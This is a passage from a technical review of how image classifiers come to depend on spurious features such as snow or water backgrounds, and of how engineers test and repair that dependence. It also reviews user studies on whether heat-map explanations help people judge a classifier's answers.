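The newest methods use language models to propose what a classifier might be responding to. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers whose weights and training data are secret. It starts with a general description, such as "a picture of a bird". An image generator turns the description into a picture, and the classifier scores the picture for the chosen label. One language-model agent then suggests how to change the description, and another rewrites it. *UNBOX* repeats these steps up to 1,000 times.

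The agents don't receive a gradient, so the software describes the classifier's response in words. It compares the latest score $s_t$ with a running average $\bar{s}_{t-1}$ of the earlier ones:

$$T_t = s_t - \bar{s}_{t-1}$$

If $T_t$ is positive, the software gives the instruction to continue in the same direction. It also suggests larger changes when the score is far from its target. It takes individual words from successful descriptions, generates a picture from each word alone and keeps the five words whose pictures score highest. For the ImageNet label "snorkel", water, waves and sea animals often raised the score more than the snorkel itself.

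Carnemolla and colleagues also tested the method on the Waterbirds dataset. When an image-captioning model described the generated pictures that scored highly, the prominent details included "water" for water birds and "branch" for land birds. The researchers used such words to find training pictures with less common combinations of bird and background, then retrained the classifier with more emphasis on the group where it did worst. Accuracy for the worst combination was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% with the true background labels. Overall accuracy was 91.0%, down from 97.3%.

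The words were evidently good enough to sort the photographs, but they are weaker evidence that the search discovered the fault. An image generator prompted for a duck will usually add water, and the model that describes the image will mention the water even if the classifier uses only the duck. The test on Waterbirds doesn't include a classifier that ignores the background, so we don't know how often the method would report a background dependence that doesn't exist. The dataset's fault is also well known, so nobody needed the search to reveal it.

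Each step takes about 15 seconds on two powerful graphics processors, so a label that needs all 1,000 steps takes over four hours. The search also depends on finding words for what the classifier responds to. It had trouble with "howler monkey", where the photographs often show dense foliage with subtle textures and shapes that are hard to describe. Snow should be much easier to find because there is a common word for it. But if the classifier responds to any pale area along the bottom of the picture, a generated snowfield would also raise the "wolf" score, and the search might report "snow" instead.

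## Testing the suspicion and repairing the classifier

Suppose an engineer has looked through heat maps for a wolf and husky classifier, noticed snow in many of them, and now suspects that the classifier depends on it. More maps won't settle the question, because they may be unfaithful and don't show which property of the snow matters. An experiment can, and it has five steps:

1. State a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong, such as "snow under a husky makes the classifier answer 'wolf'".
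2. Change the snow and nothing else, and record whether the answer changes.
3. Measure accuracy separately for each combination of animal and background.
4. Repair the training data or the classifier.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on photographs that played no part in the repair.

### Adding snow and swapping backgrounds

For step 2, the engineer can use the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues defined in their 2022 study and used to sort faulty classifiers from clean ones. It applies to photographs that lack the suspected feature $c$ and that the classifier $f$ does not already give the linked label $j$:

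$$SC_{c,j}(f) = P\bigl(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

Here $x + c$ is the photograph with the feature added. To test the snow hypothesis, the engineer takes snowless photographs that the classifier labels "husky", adds snow to each, and counts how many labels change to "wolf". Because the score measures dependence on the feature rather than error, it includes changes that correct a mistake, as when adding snow to a photograph of a wolf on grass changes the label from "husky" to "wolf".

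Counting changed labels can miss a partial dependence on snow. If snow raises the "wolf" score from 0.1 to 0.4, the label stays "husky", although the same increase would have changed the label of a blurrier dog. The engineer should record the scores as well as the labels. Pasting in grass with the same software is a useful control, because if grass changes the answers as often as snow does, the pasting itself is causing the changes. Pasting in pale sand would help to show whether the classifier is responding to snow or only to brightness.

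A background-swap test replaces the whole background. The engineer cuts out an animal, pastes it onto a snowy background and a snowless one, and compares the classifier's two outputs. Both pictures should be composites so that any traces of the cutting appear in both.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, separate the two sources of evidence completely. They test a classifier on the object alone, against a uniform average colour, and on the suspected feature alone. The difference between the two accuracies is the foreground preference:

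$$\Phi = A_{\text{object}} - A_{\text{feature}}$$

A classifier that responds only to snow would give every animal on a plain background the same label and get half of them right. On backgrounds without animals, it would always give the label linked to that background. Its foreground preference would be 50 − 100 = −50 percentage points.

### One thousand test photographs in four groups

Step 3 requires a test set sorted by animal and background. The table compares a pure snow detector with a hypothetical repaired classifier on 1,000 photographs, 95% of which follow the rule that wolves stand on snow and huskies don't.

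| Group | Photographs | Snow detector | Repaired classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves on snow | 475 | 475 right (100%) | 437 right (92%) |
| Wolves without snow | 25 | 0 right (0%) | 20 right (80%) |
| Huskies without snow | 475 | 475 right (100%) | 437 right (92%) |
| Huskies on snow | 25 | 0 right (0%) | 20 right (80%) |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 950 right (95%) | 914 right (91.4%) |
| Average of the four groups | | 50% | 86% |

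The snow detector has higher held-out accuracy than the repaired classifier, so an engineer who looked only at that number would reject the repair. But when all four groups are equally common, the snow detector is right half the time, no better than chance. Researchers usually report accuracy on the worst group, which the repair raises from 0% to 80%.

The figures for the rare groups are imprecise because each group has only 25 photographs. If the classifier gets 20 of the 25 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. With 400 photographs per group, the interval would extend about four points either way. An engineer who wants to compare two repairs should therefore first collect more photographs of wolves on grass.

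### Balancing the photographs

The most direct repair is to photograph wolves without snow and huskies on it, then retrain. If that is too expensive, the engineer can make better use of the few counterexamples already in the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, describe three ways of balancing labels, which also work for groups. For a training set with the same proportions as the table, they would be:

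- Subsetting: keep 25 photographs from each group and discard the other 900.
- Upsampling: show the classifier each rare photograph 19 times as often as a common one.
- Upweighting: multiply the penalty for a mistake on a rare photograph by 19.

Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average, while subsetting discards most of the data. None of the three is reliably best. Hill and colleagues note, in reviewing earlier results on balancing labels, that subsetting can substantially lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and that upsampling and upweighting can do the same on a collection of celebrity portraits.

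The choice of photographs matters too. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selects small training sets from Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 52.3% with a random selection and 63.7% when the group proportions matched those of the paper's own selection, in which 18.8% of the pictures were counterexamples. With the same proportions but deliberately difficult pictures, it was 52.2%, so the extra counterexamples brought no gain over random selection.

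### Weighting the worst group

With fixed weights, the engineer has to guess in advance how much extra attention a rare group needs. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. The engineer first labels every training photograph with its group. Training then aims to minimise the average error of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

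$L_g$ is the average training error in group $g$, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. In practice, the software gives each group a weight and raises it while that group's error is high. In the 2026 experiments by Roder and Schweighofer, this method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 82.2% and overall accuracy from 93.6% to 94.8%.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on snow may still have learned to recognise muzzles. In that case the fault is mainly in the last layer, which decides how much each feature counts towards each label, and the engineer can repair it cheaply:

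1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Collect held-out photographs with equal numbers from each group.
4. Reset the last layer and train it on these photographs alone.

This method, deep feature reweighting, needs group labels only for the photographs in step 3. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.7%.

Other researchers had reported gains even when the held-out photographs were as unbalanced as the training set, which would have meant that the method didn't need better-balanced photographs. Hill and colleagues first suspected that the two-stage procedure itself favours a fairer rule, but their measurements didn't support this. They then varied the ratio of rare to common photographs in both stages from 0.05 to 1. The benefit comes mainly from the balance, since retraining brought significant gains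 only when the held-out photographs were better balanced than the training set. On Waterbirds, the results of retraining the last layer correlated above 0.9 with those of training the whole network across these ratios.

One variant, automatic feature reweighting, needs no group labels. It gives each held-out photograph a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma \hat{p}}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability the original network assigned to the correct label and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma = 4$, a photograph with a probability of 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with 0.95. Since the snow detector fails on wolves without snow, this method mostly gives more weight to the rare groups. But it also gives more weight to blurred and mislabelled photographs, which may be why it reached only 78.6% in Roder and Schweighofer's comparison.

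The original husky classifier would be a poor candidate for these repairs. It was already a single layer trained on frozen early features, which would give it little besides snow for recognising wolves. Its training set also had no counterexamples that could be given more weight.

### Swapping the backgrounds automatically

If the rare combinations don't exist, the engineer can make them. Roder and Schweighofer's method does this for a whole training set:

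1. A person divides a few hundred photographs into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and marks the patches that contain the animal.
2. A small network learns from these marks to separate animal from background in all the other photographs.
3. A generative model fills the hole that each animal leaves in its background.
4. The software rotates, resizes and moves each animal and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.
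5. The classifier trains on the composites, with the animal's original label.

For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 photographs in just over four hours. Nobody has to label the backgrounds, because the software draws them equally from photographs of water birds and of land birds, which breaks most of the correlation. The filling in step 3 can be crude, and using the average colour of the remaining background lowered accuracy by only about two points. Careless marking in step 1 is more harmful. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply when the marks covered only patches entirely inside the bird.

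The table compares the repairs on Waterbirds, with and without the 240 training pictures that show a bird on the "wrong" background. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then overall accuracy, for a ResNet-50.

| Repair | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% / 93.6% | 33.4% / 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% / 94.8% | 27.6% / 65.3% |
| Last layer, balanced groups | 90.7% / 94.3% | 15.1% / 60.1% |
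| Last layer, automatic weights | 78.6% / 88.5% | 22.2% / 64.2% |
| Swapped backgrounds | 93.0% / 95.0% | 92.2% / 95.1% |

Without counterexamples, every repair that depends on them did worse than no repair. Generic distortions of the training pictures, such as blending two pictures or changing their colours, also did worse, leaving accuracy on the worst group at 15.9%. Swapping the backgrounds worked almost as well as before. It also worked on a vision transformer, with 89.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 21.4% for ordinary training.

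I think the Waterbirds results overstate how well this method works. The dataset's pictures are birds pasted onto backgrounds, so the repaired classifier trained on pictures made in much the same way as the test pictures. The gain was smaller on the *Spawrious* collection of computer-generated dog pictures, which are not composites. In its hardest version, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also tuned the settings on Waterbirds with the rare combinations available, which an engineer without counterexamples could not have done, and kept those settings for the harder test.

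The method also can't remove a spurious feature on the animal, such as a collar that only the huskies wear. And it trains the classifier to ignore backgrounds altogether, which is a mistake if the engineer has decided some context is useful.

All these repairs require access to the training process. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that an unmodified CLIP model has a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% on Waterbirds. Two methods that use no labelled bird pictures raised this to 59.2% and 64.9%, still below the figure for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds.

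### Penalising attention to the background

Another family of repairs uses the heat map itself as a training signal. Dembinsky and colleagues trace the approach to *Right for the Right Reasons*, a 2017 paper by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez. The engineer outlines the animal in the training photographs, and the software computes a gradient map for each one during training. The network then receives a penalty for any part of the map that lies outside the outline:

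$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\bigl\|\xi \odot (1 - E)\bigr\|_1$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, $\xi$ is the heat map scaled to add up to 1, and $E$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. The second term is therefore the share of the map that falls on the background, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A related penalty is lower when the map has the same shape as the outline.

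An engineer can also use the outlines to change the pictures instead of the maps. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) tried both approaches. It added random noise outside the important region, but the networks overfitted to the noise and became less accurate on clean pictures. Leaving the noise out of about half the training batches gave a better compromise.

Dembinsky and colleagues compared the two approaches on small pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. They added one of three spurious features: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the label, or a tint over the whole picture. They trained some networks with a penalty on the heat map and others on the original pictures plus copies that showed only the clothing. In the test pictures, they assigned the spurious feature at random, so it no longer helped predict the label.

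The map penalties raised the clothing's share of the map scores by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone improved the maps less, but raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It helped most with the corner square and with strongly correlated backgrounds, and less with the tint, which remains on the clothing after the background is removed.

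Even the better result is modest. The networks also kept training on the original pictures, in which the planted feature still predicted the label, whereas Roder and Schweighofer's classifier trained only on composites. The figures may slightly overstate every method's performance, since the researchers chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the same kind of test picture. The map penalties gained little even with this advantage.

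### Why a clean map does not prove a repair

A network can lower the penalty on its heat map by no longer using the snow, or by using it in a way that the attribution method doesn't detect. The penalty doesn't distinguish between these solutions, so training can lead to the second if it is easier to reach.

This is possible because a map measures only one aspect of the dependence. A gradient map can stay dark over snow that determines the answer, as long as slightly more or less snow makes no difference. Penalising the gradient encourages this insensitivity to small changes, but it may not reduce the classifier's dependence on the snow.

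Dembinsky and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their penalties used the plain gradient, and the improvement carried over well to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also rely on gradients. The improvement was weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the picture, all of which change the picture substantially and rerun the network. The researchers compare the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

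In one case, a combination of repairs improved accuracy, reduced dependence on the corner square and moved the maps onto the clothing. But the maps became less faithful, as measured by a test that removes pixels in order of their scores. The researchers interpret this to mean that the maps had changed more than the network's behaviour had. Someone who saw only the new maps would have overestimated how complete the repair was.

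*Where Not to Learn* (2026) also trains networks with constraints on their attributions. Its maps concentrate better on the object, but the paper likewise states that this alone does not show less causal reliance on the background.

The engineer could also make the opposite mistake and discard a successful repair. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that the maps depend more on what stands out in a picture than on what is informative for the task. If so, a bright patch of snow could remain highlighted after the classifier has stopped using it. In both cases, the spurious score and the group accuracies show whether the repair worked, because neither depends on the map.

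### Removing concepts and retraining

Some classifiers make their intermediate steps visible. A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture for a list of concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "beach", and then computes the label from these scores alone. An engineer can delete "beach" from the list. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested whether such deletions are enough to repair a model. Six people looked through the concept lists of two such models and marked the spurious concepts.

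One model, PIP-Net, learns its concepts as patches of training pictures. The other, Post-hoc CBM, uses CLIP to score concepts described in words. The table gives worst-group and overall accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Treatment | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% / 92.3% | 25.8% / 63.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% / 92.6% | 13.9% / 61.2% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% / 92.4% | 33.2% / 66.9% |
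| Removal and corrected retraining | 79.4% / 93.7% | 51.9% / 73.6% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net a little and harmed Post-hoc CBM, probably because that model has only 10 to 30 concepts and had few useful ones left. Ordinary retraining restored the reliance on the background. After concepts such as "sea" and "forest" were removed from Post-hoc CBM, the retrained model relied on "water" and "bamboo" instead, because any concept that indicated the background still helped to predict the labels of the training pictures.

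The corrected retraining therefore changes the training data as well:

1. The software records how strongly each training picture shows the removed concepts.
2. It makes a copy of these records with the labels shuffled, so that concepts and labels are unrelated.
3. A small classifier learns to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a given combination of label and concept scores comes from the shuffled copy.
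4. Each picture receives the weight $u = \eta / (1 - \eta)$.
5. The software pastes or blends removed concepts into pictures with low weights, and the model trains on the result.

Suppose the 1,000 wolves and huskies from the earlier table were training photographs. After shuffling, each of the four combinations would have about 250. A wolf on snow then has $\eta = 250/(250+475) \approx 0.34$ and a weight of about 0.53, while a wolf without snow has $\eta = 250/(250+25) \approx 0.91$ and a weight of 10. The weights in each group add up to 250, so the method balances the groups without anyone labelling the backgrounds.

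The gains varied a lot between runs. For Post-hoc CBM, the 51.9% average had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, and reweighting without step 5 averaged slightly higher, at 55.6%. Enouen and Galhotra also used a language model to choose the concepts. On celebrity portraits, this raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered overall accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. The method marks a concept as spurious for the whole task, so it can't keep "snow" for one label and remove it for another.

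A repaired classifier can start relying on a different background feature, which is a good reason to test more than the original hypothesis. A wolf classifier that no longer responds to snow might now rely on pine trees, and a test that only adds and removes snow would not detect this.

### What the map contributed

Most of this work did not involve a heat map. Once the engineer has sorted the test photographs into four groups, the 0% accuracy for wolves without snow and for huskies on snow exposes the fault more clearly than any map. Group DRO, balanced retraining and background swapping don't use maps either. The penalty on the map, the repair that relied most directly on maps, improved accuracy less than training on the object alone.

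The heat map suggested which groups to compare. Someone has to think of snow before computing the accuracy for wolves without it, and the same photographs could equally be sorted by time of day, camera or the presence of a fence. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts repair methods by their need for group labels. Group DRO needs them for training, methods such as deep feature reweighting need them only for a validation set, and a few need none. ExMap, one of those few, uses heat maps to help make up for the missing labels. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses attribution in the repair itself, to edit a trained network, and reports that only ten cleaned pictures were needed to substantially reduce background dependence on the Waterbirds dataset.

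An engineer can sometimes find the groups without a heat map. In the worked example, the snow detector makes 50 mistakes, on 25 photographs of wolves without snow and 25 of huskies on snow. Someone who laid these photographs side by side would probably notice the pattern, as some students in the original experiment apparently did.

A heat map is most valuable when the test set has no wolves without snow and no huskies on snow, because a classifier that relies on snow then makes no mistakes to examine. The highlighted snow may be the only hint that the engineer should photograph a wolf on grass and test the classifier on it.

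## Heat maps shown to the people who use a classifier

Somebody who only receives the answer "wolf" can't retrain the classifier, and seldom sees a heat map in the first place.

### Who sees explanations in practice

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists, mainly in technology and finance, whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so worked at some twenty organisations, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. Around half of this second group were researchers or engineers, and a third were executives. People in this group described which explanations their organisation used, in what context, and who saw them.

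Attribution methods were the most popular kind of explanation. Engineers were the main audience for explanations and mostly used them to check a model before release. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployed uses. Engineers received the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in the other three. None of the explanations was meant for the person whose loan, insurance or post the model was assessing.

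One company used heat maps on videos of drivers' faces. Its engineers expected a smile detector to respond to the mouth, and they used the maps to check this. A detector for raised cheeks also responded to the mouth, because people who smile tend to raise their cheeks. The company had not shown the maps to any drivers. Its engineers could look through the maps for one video but found no useful way to combine maps from 100 million frames.

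The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations from users. Some methods are too slow to run while a customer waits, and some could leak information about the model or its training data. Many organisations had not decided what an explanation should achieve. Explanations also often conflicted with subject experts' judgement, partly because the explanations reflected spurious correlations, so some organisations had experts vet them before users saw them.

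If experts hold back explanations that look wrong, users will mostly see the reassuring ones. But an explanation that reveals a spurious correlation is what an engineer is looking for, and it might be the most important one for a user to see.

We can't infer from the interviews what share of companies show explanations to users, because the organisations were not a random sample. Practice may also have changed since 2020.

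### The same map for an engineer and a user

Suppose somebody wants to adopt a dog they have seen in a photograph, and a classifier that only detects snow labels the animal "wolf". The heat map highlights the snow. An engineer would take this as a reason to test the classifier, but the user wants to know whether the animal is a wolf.

In the worked example with 1,000 test photographs, the snow detector labels 500 of them "wolf". Of these, 475 show wolves and 25 show huskies, all on snow. A faithful map would mark the snow in all 500. The engineer would be right to call the classifier faulty, but 95% of these labels are correct, so a user who rejected every label with a snowy map would be wrong 19 times out of 20. At a dog shelter, which has huskies but no wolves, the same user would be right every time. The maps would look the same in both places, so the user also needs to know how common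 wolves and huskies are where the classifier is used.

Unreliable answers are harder to spot when the heat map highlights the animal. Suppose that the maps of the repaired classifier from the same example mark the animal's head. On pictures without snow, the classifier answers "wolf" for 20 of the 25 wolves but also for 38 of the 475 huskies. Only 20 of these 58 answers (34%) are correct, because huskies far outnumber wolves. A highlighted muzzle would probably reassure a user, even though about two in three "wolf" answers are wrong.

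An engineer could compare the 38 misclassified huskies and perhaps notice that most have unusually grey faces. The user has only one photograph and one map. The map highlights the head, as it would if the classifier were right. Rudin's husky is an extreme example, with nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

Users can sometimes run their own test. The owner of a husky could photograph the dog again on grass and submit the new picture, but a patient can't easily have a second X-ray at another hospital just to check the software.

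A dog owner who wants to contest an answer may get more from the map. If it marks the snow, the owner can object that the classifier relied on the snow instead of the dog. The objection only works if the map is faithful, the owner reads it correctly, and somebody with the power to change the decision will listen. If the map marks the muzzle, it gives the owner no grounds for an objection, even when the answer is wrong.

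### Judging a single answer

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use visual explanations to tell a classifier's correct predictions from incorrect ones. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph with an explanation and rated how confident they were that the classifier's prediction was correct. The researchers hid the label names so that participants had to rely on the explanation instead of their own knowledge.

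With Grad-CAM maps on photographs of birds, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. We can calculate how much a user learns from finding such a map convincing:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{convinced})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{convinced})} = \frac{0.724}{0.672}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

The first fraction on the right is only about 1.08. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, a convincing map raises the probability that its answer is right to 81%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 77%. Participants did better on everyday objects from ImageNet, where they believed 70.8% of correct predictions and 55.2% of incorrect ones. At the same 80% accuracy, a convincing map there raises the probability to 84%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 72%.

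In another task, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different label, and chose the one for the correct label. For birds that the classifier had recognised, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time. When the classifier was wrong, this fell to 26.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the maps were almost useless in the cases where a user would need them. Showing the names of the labels did not help in the ImageNet version of the task.

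*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which different people do very differently, and for presenting some explanations in a way that does not match how the model works. The second objection applies to methods that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures, not to heat maps. The first could affect the confidence ratings, but choosing one map out of four does not require a scale.

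People using a classifier in a real setting would know which label it had chosen, so Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people photographs with the classifier's label and confidence score and asked whether each label was correct. Before each question, everyone also saw a short definition of the label and three randomly chosen training pictures of it. Some participants saw nothing more, while others also saw either a heat map or the three training pictures with that label most similar to the photograph.

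One of the heat maps came from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the classifier. It served as a check on whether explaining the classifier made any difference. The table gives the average accuracy on a deliberately difficult mixture of images, in which two thirds of the labels were wrong. Half of the wrong labels came from adversarial images, which the researchers had subtly altered to fool the classifier.

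| Additional information | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map (pixels that best preserve the label's score) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The similar pictures helped most with everyday objects. With dog breeds, no explanation helped people more than the confidence score alone, and two made them significantly worse at the task. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heat maps often mark the main object whether the classifier is right or wrong. For dogs, a map might mark a large part of the body without showing which feature mattered.

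The maps look more useful on unaltered photographs. The researchers weighted their results by how often easy and hard pictures occur in practice, and compared people's accuracy with that of a simple rule that accepts a label if the confidence score is high enough. For everyday objects, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, and people who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time. People shown heat maps beat the rule by about 6 to 8 percentage points, reaching 88.8% at best. This is one of the better results for heat maps as a decision aid.

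But the maps from the program that ignores the classifier also brought people at least 6 points above the automatic rule, so much of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object, not from explaining the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also found that people with these maps tended to reject more labels, which helps when the classifier is wrong. With ordinary photographs of dogs, people who saw heat maps did worse than the rule.

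Knowing how the maps work doesn't seem to be enough. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time. With so few people, this comparison is only suggestive.

### Maps that marked the wall

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) came close to testing the husky picture on users. They asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs, randomly assigning them to different versions of the task. Most participants also saw a model's guess, and some saw an integrated-gradients map with it.

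All the guesses came from the same good model, but some of the maps came from a second model, trained on pictures in which the brightness of the background depended on the person's age. These maps often marked the background as well as the face. Another set of maps showed random blobs around the edge of the picture. The table gives the average error for the main versions.

| What participants saw | Average error in years |
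|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Photograph and the model's guess | 8.4 |
| The same, with the good model's map | 8.0 |
| The same, with the background-dependent model's map | 8.5 |
| The same, with a random map | 8.7 |
| The model's guess, presented as coming from "Pat the AI" | 8.0 |

Showing people the model's guess made them more accurate. Adding a heat map made no significant difference, and neither did the quality of the map. People did as well when the model was given a name and a cartoon face as when they were shown the best map.

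Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people stayed to the model's guess. Bad maps did not significantly reduce trust, but the uncertainty was large. The data are compatible with random maps moving people up to about a year and a half further from the guess, so the study could have missed a smaller loss of trust.

Some participants noticed the problem. One called the maps "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another said the model was poor at finding the face, but accepted its estimates because the ages sounded mostly right. Similarly, the 54 testers of dog classifiers relied mainly on the labels.

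Ignoring a bad map was sensible in this experiment because the guess next to it came from a good model, although the participants could not have known that. If the guess had come from the background-dependent model, the map would have been a valid warning, but there is little evidence that people would have acted on it. A stricter test would show participants the faulty model's guesses with its own maps, on photographs where the background no longer matches the age.

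### When many maps help

Heat maps are more helpful when people use them to learn how a classifier generally behaves. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark that Fel and colleagues later used for CRAFT. On this benchmark, people with Grad-CAM maps were much better at predicting the answers of a biased husky and wolf classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones without seeing any maps. About 240 people took part in each of the three versions of the experiment.

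One version used leaves from two plant families that people can't easily separate by shape. Participants without maps correctly predicted 75% of the classifier's answers on average, while those with plain gradient maps predicted 85%. The maps apparently directed participants to details they would not otherwise have considered, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. The plain gradient was the best method for leaves but did not significantly help with the huskies and wolves, where Grad-CAM was best.

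Colin and colleagues also tested maps that mark eye-catching regions without using the classifier. On the husky photographs, people shown these maps predicted the classifier's output slightly less accurately than people shown no maps. People therefore needed information about the classifier itself, not just a reason to look harder at the picture. This strengthens the case that Grad-CAM was useful on these photographs.

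The researchers also investigated why none of the maps helped with red and kit foxes. The maps failed where the marked regions looked alike for both labels. With the husky and wolf classifier, by contrast, the marked backgrounds were snow and grass, which are easy to tell apart. The researchers had first suspected that the fox maps were less faithful or more complicated, but their measurements supported neither explanation.

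The benefit was smaller in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, which used a classifier with no planted fault. Sixty-four people with technical backgrounds predicted whether the classifier would recognise the animal in each of 14 photographs of cats and horses. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar pictures and the classifier's results on them. Their predictions were right 55.1% of the time without heat maps of the 12 pictures, and about 6 percentage points more often with them.

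Participants found the network's mistakes especially hard to predict. Across all versions of the study, they predicted 79.4% of its correct recognitions, but only 46.9% of the cases where it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of those where it missed one. They expected the network to be right on about two-thirds of the photographs, but the researchers had chosen pictures on which it was right only 43% of the time. The researchers did not fully balance the order of the tasks, so the differences between types of mistake are tentative.

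The maps also changed what people paid attention to. When participants described what the network responded to, 84% of the features named by those with maps were parts of the animal, such as legs and ears, compared with 55% for those without maps, who more often mentioned the background or colour. If the network depends on overall brightness, a map could therefore lead people away from the right explanation.

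In both studies, people saw a series of photographs with the classifier's answers and looked for a rule. This is closer to an engineer's work than to a user's, though many participants were not engineers. The 27 students in the original husky experiment also saw a series of ten photographs. An organisation that wants to use maps to inform its users might do better to show them a dozen well-chosen examples during training than a single map with each decision.

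### Rated trust and measured judgement

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system or how well they understand it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on human decisions with AI, distinguishes these subjective ratings from objective measures, such as the accuracy of the final decision, how often people agree with the system, and how often they switch to its answer after first giving a different one. More agreement is an improvement only if it happens mainly when the system is right.

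People's ratings of how well they understand an explanation method can differ widely from how well they perform with it. In *HIVE*, participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 out of 5 before the task and 3.8 after it. The rating dropped to 3.5 after they learned their scores. Several had expected to do better, and none reported doing better than expected.

The same participants still wanted explanations, even though the explanations had hardly helped them recognise mistakes. Kim and colleagues asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with them. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

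Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, changed how several networks were trained to make their maps cleaner and more stable. Sixty-five people rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. But on ImageNette, a small collection of photographs, the changed network recognised 66.6% of ordinary test pictures, while a normally trained one recognised 96.3%. Most of the loss came from training the network to resist malicious changes to its input, which has its own benefits. Still, someone who chose the classifier with the more trustworthy-looking maps could end up with the less accurate one.

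Written explanations carry a similar risk. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people received a prediction, alone or with reasons written by a language model. They relied on the predictions more when they saw reasons, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and their decisions did not become meaningfully more accurate. A fluent paragraph about the animal's muzzle could persuade people more than a coloured patch does, without being better evidence.

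There is some evidence in the other direction. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could see and correct a model's concepts were 75% accurate, and those who also had heat maps were 81.7% accurate. The difference was not statistically significant, even in a one-sided test (p = 0.09), so a larger study would be needed to confirm it.

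### Decisions about individual patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors with decisions about individual patients. One of their examples is a heat map for pneumonia on a chest X-ray, which is as ambiguous as the highlighted snow. The marked area may contain the edge of the heart and a texture produced by the scanner as well as a cloudy patch of lung, but the doctor is likely to assume that the classifier responded to the cloudy patch.

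They recommend thorough testing instead, including on patients from other hospitals, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use. They do accept that developers and auditors can use explanations to find faults.

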